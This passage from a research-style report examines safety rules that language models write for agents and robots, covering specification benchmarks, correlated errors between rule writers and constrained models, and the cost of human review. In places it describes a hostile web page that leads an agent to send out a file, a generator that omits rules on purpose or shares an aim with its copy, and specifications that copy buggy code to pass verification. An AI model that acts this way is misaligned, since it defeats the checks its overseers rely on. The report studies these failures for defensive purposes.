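| Bisharat and colleagues | Strongest of those tested | Is well-formed | 87 | Has the required properties | 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Is well-formed | 80.5 | Matches the requirement | 26.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Is well-formed | 78.05 | Passes all good and bad cases | 28.05 |
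| Agarwal and colleagues | gpt5.3-codex | Accepts all good cases | 76.6 | Also rejects all bad cases | 57.8 |
| *Beyond Postconditions* | GPT-4o | Is right on sample inputs | 75.9 | Passes a verifier's check of all inputs | 13.4 |

Some of the stricter figures partly measure the proving software. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 28.05 percent, and the experts' specifications scored 30.49 percent with the same prover. A gap this small is weak evidence that the model writes worse specifications than experts do. GPT-4o's 13.4 percent may be too low for a similar reason.

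The drop for gpt5.3-codex is more reliable, because Agarwal and colleagues could run specifications directly on the test cases when a proof was inconclusive. The model wrote a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly, so the wrong specifications often weren't due to misunderstanding the problem. The best model in that study, gemini-3.1pro, passed all the good and bad cases on 77.8 percent of problems, so the size of the gap varies by model.

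The choice of bad cases also matters. In the study by Yang and colleagues, every specification that accepted the good cases also rejected the bad ones. But the study used simpler problems, and its bad cases were correct programs that had been automatically altered, which are probably easier to catch than a competitor's hack.

Wang and colleagues found that a faulty program passed with 33 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications and 83 of GPT-5.4-mini's 490. In 27 of GPT-5.5's 33, the specification followed the program's error, and in the other 6 it was merely too weak. GPT-5.5's score of 26.0 percent may be too low, because the researchers' software couldn't classify 303 of its specifications and they counted none of these as faithful.

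Giving GPT-5.5 the code made its specifications easier to prove but not necessarily more faithful to the requirement. For correct programs, 36.6 percent of its specifications passed verification when it was given only the code, compared with 25.2 percent when it was also given the requirement. One program counted the cells in a diamond-shaped grid with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement as well, it described how the grid grows step by step, which was closer to the requirement's wording, but the verifier could not prove it. A developer who kept whichever specification passed would keep the copy, which could never reveal an error in the formula.

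Automatic repair can create the same pressure. When models used the verifier's results to revise their specifications, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications for faulty programs peaked after one round of revision and then fell. Generators that learn safety rules from logs of an agent's past behaviour may face a similar risk, because a harmful habit in the logs can look like normal work.

These percentages may not carry over to safety rules. Programming problems usually have exact requirements, unlike a rule such as "protect customer data". But many safety rules only forbid something, while these specifications had to describe everything a program should do. There is little evidence on agents themselves. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They also give seven of the nine main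 claims in their survey the lowest certainty rating.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans that rely on specifications would extend this approach to the effects of powerful AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing can't provide this level of assurance, and note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

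"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks safety specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every situation. Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, such as robot constitutions, are at level 2. At level 5, AI writes the parts of a specification and people audit every part. RoboGuard's generator already writes formal rules, but they take effect without people auditing them.

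Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but the guarantee weakens quickly, to only about 37 percent with ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because a system could predict the world well without giving people a model they can inspect. Their third reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them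 explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them easier to get right.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy, but fewer useful actions can be proven safe. They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases, and propose using narrower substitutes or several specifications at once. A substitute such as "no collisions" is much easier to check, but it can again allow actions that people would not accept.

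### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

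The programme has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

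In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also says that rapid progress has disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Both changes weaken the original idea of how guarantees would govern the most powerful systems, though neither refutes the mathematics.

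The revised plan also makes specifications more important. As AI takes over more of the proving, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit. Part of the programme funds tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try this. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, put formally verified software on a helicopter, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers. In 2025, Dalrymple's favoured example was a formally verified firewall. It is far easier to state exactly which connections a firewall should allow than to define harm.

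## When the rule writer and the constrained model fail together

A missing rule does no harm if the constrained model would have acted safely anyway. For example, a coding agent that never touches customer records doesn't need a rule against deleting them. The danger is a double failure, in which the rule writer omits a rule for a case where the constrained model acts unsafely. How often this happens depends on how often each model fails and whether they fail in the same cases.

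### What correlation does to the odds

Suppose that the generator fails to write an adequate rule for a share p of hazards, and that the constrained model would act unsafely in a share q of them if nothing stopped it. The share in which both fail is

P(both) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where r is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and only pq remains. If the two models are wrong equally often and always in the same cases, r is 1.

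With both error rates at 10 percent, the square root is 0.09. Errors coincide in 1 percent of cases if they are independent, and in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, if their correlation r is 0.5. Without any rules, the constrained model would act unsafely in 10 percent of cases, so the same generator prevents nine-tenths of the unsafe actions when r is 0 but less than half when r is 0.5. Measuring the generator's omission rate wouldn't reveal this difference, because the rate is 10 percent either way.

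Correlation also reduces the benefit of a better generator. Halving the omission rate to 5 percent would halve the double failures if the errors were independent. If r stayed at 0.5, double failures would fall only from 5.5 to 3.8 percent.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. The predicted gain in reliability assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each used the same specification to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had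 to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students' shared teachers don't explain the overlap.

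A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking that the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. In one of these faults, more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. The study combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. More than half of these never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with a predicted 115. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead computed the circle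 that passes through all three, which can be larger, and this error recurred across products and languages.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The gain came mostly from outvoting unusual mistakes, since the worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group failed 419. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

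### How alike language models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the researchers measured only the agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

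A κ of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, κ equals r when both models have the same error rate. Two models with 10 percent error rates would agree on 82 percent of these questions by chance. If r is 0.5, they agree on 91 percent, so κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is also 0.5. The version Goel and colleagues used also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

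Models were sorted into five bands by accuracy, and each was compared only with other developers' models in its band. Mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Similarity also affected how models graded each other. Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An enforcer that is itself a model could have a similar bias and approve a mistaken action because it would have made the same mistake.

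*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. This rate differs from r because it leaves out how often both models are wrong, but it is better evidence that their mistakes have a common source.

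Having the same developer raised two models' agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. Accuracy had a comparable or larger effect. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy on the smaller leaderboard, and 5 points more often on the larger. Models from different companies aren't necessarily distinct, either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

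*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r itself with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and it was 0.60 on a second dataset about safety. Two of these judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60 percent of the time. The second judge therefore caught only about 40 percent of the first judge's mistakes. A coin toss would catch 50 percent, though it would also reject half of the correct verdicts. Errors in the answer key could account for part of the correlation, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

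Models also share errors on other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities without answer options. Their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that extreme values don't distort, and were not noticeably more alike within model families than across them. In one text-labelling task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), pairs of generative models shared 52 percent of their errors on average, compared with about 13 percent if their errors were unrelated.

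Writing a rule is probably closer to writing code than to answering a multiple-choice question. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They found that 65.9 percent of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 71.8 percent, though there were more of these tests, which makes an overlap easier to detect. Rare hazards are a kind of edge case, so this result is discouraging for rule writing. However, the strongest models failed in more distinctive ways than the weak ones did, whereas on multiple-choice questions more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

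### What such tests can say about missing rules

A multiple-choice question names the danger for the model. Two models might both identify a lit candle near a curtain as dangerous when asked, yet both leave candles out when writing rules for a living room. Shared omissions could therefore be more common than shared wrong answers. The multiple-choice format can also create error patterns. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, beyond overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. That pattern depended mainly on one very small model.

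The two models' failures may also overlap less than the studies above suggest, because those studies gave both models the same task, whereas a generator writes rules and a constrained model acts. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, for example, gpt5.3-codex wrote correct programs for most of the problems it had specified wrongly. Focusing on a task can also lead an agent to break a rule it could state if asked, and a generator asked only about dangers may well include that rule.

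No study found so far varies the generator and the constrained model together and counts the cases in which both fail. In the closest work, Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov by pairing one generator with four agents, then three generators with one agent, DeepSeek-v4-pro. Almost no attacks on DeepSeek succeeded, even when it had written its own rules, but the test measured prompt injection, not overlooked hazards.

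Researchers could run a fuller experiment without testing every combination of generator and agent. They could give several generators the same list of hazardous situations, without naming the hazards, and record which hazards each generator's rules cover. Separately, they could run several agents through the same situations in simulation with no rules. They could then calculate r for every pairing, including each model with itself. Agents that read the rules and change their behaviour would need a further test.

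### Where shared failures come from

Models trained on similar data can have the same knowledge gaps. If few texts mention that a certain plant is poisonous to cats, a generator may not write a rule about it, and a household robot may put the plant beside the cat's bowl. Studies of model similarity are most directly relevant to this cause of joint failure.

Shared sensors or maps can make even unrelated models fail together. Suppose a robot's camera misses one hazard in twenty, and the generator and the constrained model both fail whenever it does. When the camera works, each model fails 5 percent of the time, independently. Each model's overall error rate is then just under 10 percent, both fail in 5.2 percent of cases, and r is 0.49. Replacing one of them with a model from another company would not change these figures. Giving one model an independent sensor with the same miss rate would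 cut the double failures to about 1 percent.

Software agents have the same problem when a relevant fact is missing from what they read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that every model tested broke organisational policies when the facts that made an action forbidden were hidden from it. Adding the policy to the prompt lowered the violation rate in risky cases from 95.3 to 40.7 percent. We can't blame the missing facts for all the remaining violations, but a generator without those facts would also have had trouble writing the specific rule.

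An attacker can also use hostile input to make both models fail together deliberately. A web page might contain text that leads an agent to send out a file and also leads the rule generator to permit the transfer. This attack requires both models to read the page, so several systems finish writing their rules before the agent opens anything.

The generator might also have bad aims of its own, from faulty training or tampering. The formula would still hold, but a correlation measured on accidental mistakes would be a poor estimate for a generator that omits rules on purpose. If the constrained model is a copy of the generator, the two could share an aim without communicating. Good average precision and recall would be weak evidence against this, since one deliberate omission among hundreds of sound rules barely changes either figure.

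### Models that write their own constraints

Shared failure is a particular concern when the constrained model supplies its own rules. *Your Model Already Knows*, from June 2026, describes a safety filter for the robot model π0.5 that needs no second model to identify the obstacles. The researchers found a single attention head in π0.5 that reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. At each step, the filter adds up the attention each object received over recent camera frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that size alone doesn't produce a high score. It exempts the object with the highest score and treats everything else as an obstacle. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, it exempts nothing.

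The filter handles moving obstacles well because it constantly updates its obstacles. In an extended version of SafeLIBERO with moving obstacles, the robot collided in about 27 percent of episodes, compared with 71 percent for a filter that fixed its obstacle at the start. With stationary obstacles, the collision rate was about 27 percent, compared with 21 percent for the fixed filter, although the fixed filter had perfect information from the simulator about which object to avoid.

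Suppose a user asks for a mug and π0.5 reaches for a wine glass. Because π0.5's attention is on the glass, the filter exempts the glass from protection. The robot's mistake removes the constraint, so for this kind of error the correlation between the model's failure and the filter's is close to 1. However, the filter does not share every error with π0.5. If the arm takes an unsafe path to the right mug, the filter still treats the glass as an obstacle, and a separate vision model locates it.

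The researchers recorded the attention in 80 episodes without using it to control anything. When they compared successful episodes with failed ones, early attention on the correct object was stronger in the successful episode in 89 percent of pairs. The signal that the filter depends on therefore tends to be weaker when the robot is about to fail, though the researchers present the result as good news. Weak, scattered attention is fairly safe because the filter then protects everything. Confident attention on the wrong object is not safe, and the researchers didn't count how often it happened.

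Chen and Cong (2025), in *AGENTGUARD*, had a software agent write its own sandbox rules, which limit what it can do on a computer. They used Aider, a coding agent, with GPT-4o planning its tool calls. The planner lists dangerous ways of combining its tools, then writes and runs a test for each to see whether the harm occurs. A second component then writes rules for SELinux, the access-control system in Linux, and the planner reruns the tests to see whether the rules block them. In the prototype, GPT-4o also wrote the rules.

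Chen and Cong argue that the planner suits this job well because it knows its tools and will propose sequences it might really carry out. Running the tests is also a strength because it exposes rules that don't work. GPT-4o often referred to file labels such as "sensitive_t" without creating them, and only a very few of its rules could take effect. The prototype came out of a 2024 hackathon and used one agent and one model, so a current model might well write usable rules. But tests still can't reveal a danger that the planner never lists, and the agent may later run into that danger for the same reason the planner missed it.

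The design also assumes that the planner isn't compromised and will actively reveal unsafe behaviour. Chen and Cong say that the enforced rules would protect users even if an attacker compromised the agent later. That claim is reasonable for the dangers the rules cover, provided the planner was honest when it helped find them.

One safe way to use self-written rules is to let them add restrictions but not remove any, as ActPlane does. If the agent has blind spots, the only loss is the protection it fails to add.

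### Reducing the overlap

Having a different model write the constraints is the obvious way to reduce failures caused by shared training, but the measured benefit varies. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote, programs from a single model achieved 24 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent. Mixing prompts instead of models made almost no difference. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so using judges from different companies did not make their errors less correlated.

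Errors overlapped much less between models of very different strength. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was 0.07. Much of this independence was probably noise, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. A small generator could occasionally suggest a rule that a frontier model omitted, but it would also suggest many bad ones.

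The way developers combine rules from different models also matters. If two models write rules separately and the enforcer applies both lists, a hazard stays uncovered only when both models omit it. If each model omits 10 percent of hazards and the correlation between their omissions is 0.5, then 5.5 percent of hazards stay uncovered instead of 10 percent. However, every needless prohibition on either list also takes effect. A majority vote among models would avoid many of these prohibitions, but it would discard any rule that only one model wrote, and such rules are the main benefit that another model can add.

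Adding more generators soon stops helping if their errors are alike. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Their three frontier judges from different companies were worth about 1.4 independent ones. At the same correlation, even a very large group would never be worth more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures how much statistical information the votes contain and doesn't directly predict how many hazards a combined list would miss, but it gives a sense of how quickly the returns diminish.

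Giving the two models different inputs is a better remedy when the failure starts with a sensor or a missing document. A second camera on the other side of the table may help a robot more than a second language model that reads the first camera's output. For a software agent, the generator might consult the company's access records while the agent sees only the user's files. More inputs also give an attacker more places to plant text, so developers have to choose ones that outsiders can't edit.

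Isolating the rule writer protects against hostile input even when the rule writer and the constrained model are the same model. RoboGuard used GPT-4o both as the planner and to generate the safety constraints, and it stopped most attacks because the attacker's wording reached only the planner. That result doesn't show whether both would miss the same dangers, because the designers' broad rules already covered the harms in the test and GPT-4o did not have to discover an unfamiliar one.

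Having people write rules that the generator can't override is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on any model's knowledge or aims. People have blind spots too, as the 27 student programs showed, and a short list can't anticipate every combination of household objects. But it can cover the few outcomes that nobody could undo, such as the deletion of the only backup. A failure by both models would then no longer be enough to cause those outcomes, as long as the rule describes the action correctly and the enforcer can recognise it.

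## What human reviewers can catch and what review costs

Several of these systems rely on a person to read the generated rules before they take effect. ActGov sends its policy to an administrator, VeriGuard has the user check the conditions behind its proof, and Sermanet and colleagues want people to review any constitution before a robot uses it. The usual argument is that people can read rules but not the weights of a neural network. But a reviewer also has to work out what the rules permit and notice what they leave out.

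### Can people tell whether formal rules are good enough?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or used them for their interpretability. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with such specifications. The test used rules written in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can also express numerical limits and time intervals.

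Participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and carry a flag home. Each question showed a starting position and a specification, with three possible answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it but loses. Participants practised first, answered 30 questions each and earned money for every correct answer.

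On average, the reviewers were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to accept the specifications they were shown. They were usually right about valid ones, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Such specifications leave something out, which is the error that matters most for safety. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of an agent's rules could easily do the same by checking only that the rules handle a few ordinary tasks.

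People were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. People who said they were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

The researchers showed the rules as raw formulas, indented English and decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all of them were short compared with what most mobile robots would need.

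Siu and colleagues don't claim that these figures predict performance in real use. The participants were new to the task and faced no consequences for mistakes. A professional who reviews the same kind of robot every week would surely do better, but nobody has measured how much better.

### Misreading a single formula

Understanding one formula is easier than judging whether a specification is sufficient, but people still make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying the problem after a roboticist gave a talk on LTL with a mistake in the introduction, which neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. They tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL. When translating formulas into English, the students were wrong 23 to 24 percent of the time and the researchers 15 percent. The error rates for translating English into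 formulas were 47 and 28 percent, respectively.

People read linear temporal logic (LTL) better than they write it, which gives some support for having a model write the rules and a person review them. The error rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had exposed misunderstandings in an earlier round.

Some of the misreadings would be dangerous in a review. Readers often supplied an "always" that the formula didn't contain. Suppose that a generator means to keep a robot out of region 2 but leaves out the G and writes only:

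¬goto(region_2)

This forbids the robot from going there at the first moment but not later. A reviewer who mentally adds "always" will approve it. Students had even more trouble with the "until" operator. Half of them in one round, and 9 of 11 in another, read p U q as if q never had to happen. They would have misread the rule about the salmon and the pie the same way.

A better notation can help people understand a formula. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) splits long formulas into levels. If the task is to place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart, the top formula gives only the order of the three steps, and each step has its own short formula below it.

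Participants matched each formula to one of four English descriptions. They were right 65.0 percent of the time with standard formulas and 86.3 percent with hierarchical ones, and their average time per question was 78 seconds with the standard formulas and 47 with the hierarchical ones. The study had only 20 participants and four pairs of formulas, and the paired formulas weren't exactly equivalent. Luo and Liu had excluded five other people who scored poorly, so an average reader would probably do worse with both notations.

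Notation made a difference in Luo and Liu's study but not in Siu and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues' indented English and decision trees presented the same conditions in a new form, whereas Luo and Liu reorganised the task into smaller pieces. Luo and Liu's participants also had an easier question, because they only had to identify what a formula meant, not judge whether it would keep anyone safe.

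### Rules in English and in code

A rule such as "never delete anything in this folder" is much easier to understand than a nested formula, so the 45 percent figure shouldn't be applied to it directly. The tendency to accept rules is more likely to carry over to such simple rules. Siu and colleagues found no significant gain from English text, and reviewers can't see a hazard in the rules if no rule mentions it, whatever the notation.

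Code brings its own traps. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines rules that a language model wrote in Rego, a language for access permissions. When a policy was supposed to deny something, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports, the model's prohibition was wrong 62.5 percent of the time. Often the model wrote only this line:

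```
default allow := false
```

The line only sets what happens when no other rule applies, so although it looks like a ban, the action still goes ahead if another rule allows it. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60 percent of the policies that needed one, so people could reach records that weren't theirs. A reviewer has to compare the code with the original policy clause by clause to find these faults.

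There is little direct evidence on how well professionals review generated policies. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that security engineers reviewed generated policies for two systems, one in human resources and one in a security operations centre, and deployed them after minimal changes, which saved the security team time. The engineers may have changed little because the policies were good or because their review was lenient.

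### How long review takes

Suppose that a household robot needs 30 rules for a kitchen, and that its generator writes all 30 but with 60 percent precision, the figure Brunke and colleagues measured for GPT-4o. The list then contains 30/0.6 = 50 rules, of which 20 are spurious. The total review time is

T = (n/p) × m × k

where n is the number of correct rules on the list, p is the precision, m is the number of minutes a reviewer spends on each rule, and k is the number of times the generator writes a new list. If each rule takes two minutes, one review takes 100 minutes, and 40 of those go to rules that shouldn't exist.

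| When the generator writes a new list | Review time |
|---|---|
| Once, at installation | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Every working day | 8 hours 20 minutes a week |
| Ten times a day, as objects move | 16 hours 40 minutes a day |

Two minutes per rule is a guess, but not an excessive one. Luo and Liu's participants needed 78 seconds to match a standard formula to a description, and at that pace 50 rules would still take 65 minutes. Raising precision to 95 percent would shorten the list to about 32 rules, but reviewing it ten times a day at two minutes per rule would still take more than ten hours.

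Review can also cost far more than generation. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2. GPT-5.5 wrote rules for Zheng and colleagues at under 3 cents each, so review would account for nearly the whole cost of each rule. The total would still be well below the $11 they estimated for a rule written by an engineer.

These figures cover only the rules on the list. To find a missing rule, the reviewer also has to look around the kitchen and think about what could go wrong there. Rules can also be long. The 300,000-character constitution would take over three hours to read once at an ordinary speed.

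### Rules written while the system is running

RoboGuard writes new formulas whenever its map changes. If the robot's sensors detect a person in region 2, the new rule has to take effect before the robot gets there, and a reviewer who needs two minutes would be too late. If the robot stopped for each approval, it would spend most of its time waiting.

The main problem with reviewing policies for software agents is volume. If 200 employees at a company each gave an agent 20 tasks a day, a generator that writes one policy per task would produce 4,000 policies a day, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 67 hours. ClawGuard avoids a central review queue by having each user confirm the policy for their own task, but that user wants the task done and may know little about security.

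A reviewer could instead check a sample afterwards. If 1 percent of the policies are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one faulty policy. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take a sample of about 300, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault. Sampling can reveal that a generator often makes mistakes, but it will rarely stop a particular mistake in time.

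Another option, which Progent uses, is to let new restrictions take effect immediately and ask a person only about new permissions, which were rare in Progent's tests. A wrong restriction usually causes a delay, so it is safer to leave in place until someone reviews it than a wrong permission would be.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that coding agents that ask for approval too often can cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97 percent.

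A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send risky actions to a second agent for approval instead of to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The second agent reviewed 720 of them and approved 713, or 99 percent, a higher rate than that of Anthropic's users.

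In an experiment by Anthropic, an outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

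Tired users also write bad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had set a rule that automatically allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic found similar rules among its own users, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Too many review requests can therefore leave a system with weaker rules than it started with.

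All of this evidence concerns single commands, and people may be better at reviewing a policy. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those users presumably wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they notice danger. Still, it suggests that people read something that appears rarely and concerns the result they want. If a policy appeared with every request, users could soon start approving it without reading it.

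### Making review easier

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often. When Anthropic let Claude Code work inside a sandbox, with fixed limits on where it could write files and no network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84 percent. The user then has to get one boundary right instead of judging hundreds of commands.

Reviewing general rules saves even more time. RoboGuard's designer writes three broad rules, which a colleague could check in about six minutes, at two minutes each, however many formulas GPT-4o later derives from them. But the colleague would never see whether GPT-4o had recognised a hammer as a possible weapon. Listing the objects on the map that no formula mentions would be easy and would let a reviewer see some omissions, though the list could be long in a cluttered room.

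Showing reviewers only the changes works well when a generator rewrites the rules often. If 3 of the 50 kitchen rules change overnight, review takes 6 minutes instead of 100. The display has to include deleted rules, which are easy to overlook. Reviewers also won't see a rule that has become inadequate without changing, such as one that protects the "customers" folder after somebody has moved the records.

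Examples may help counter reviewers' tendency to accept rules. A display could show one action that a rule allows and one that it blocks, preferably close to the boundary between them. For the formula without "always", it might show a robot that waits for one moment and then drives into region 2, with the word "allowed" beside it. Most people would notice the fault at once. Siu and colleagues recommend pairing specifications with examples, and Greenman and colleagues think that asking readers for one sequence that satisfies a formula and one that doesn't might have prevented some errors. Neither group tested the idea. The choice of examples would also matter, since harmless ones could make a weak rule look sound.

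Software can also look for ambiguous cases and ask about them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program learns a temporal-logic rule from a teacher who only labels sequences of events as acceptable or not and answers questions in ordinary language, so the teacher never has to read a formula. The paper leaves to future work a study with human teachers, who sometimes give wrong answers.

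The benefit of asking depends on the answers people give, and one experiment was discouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

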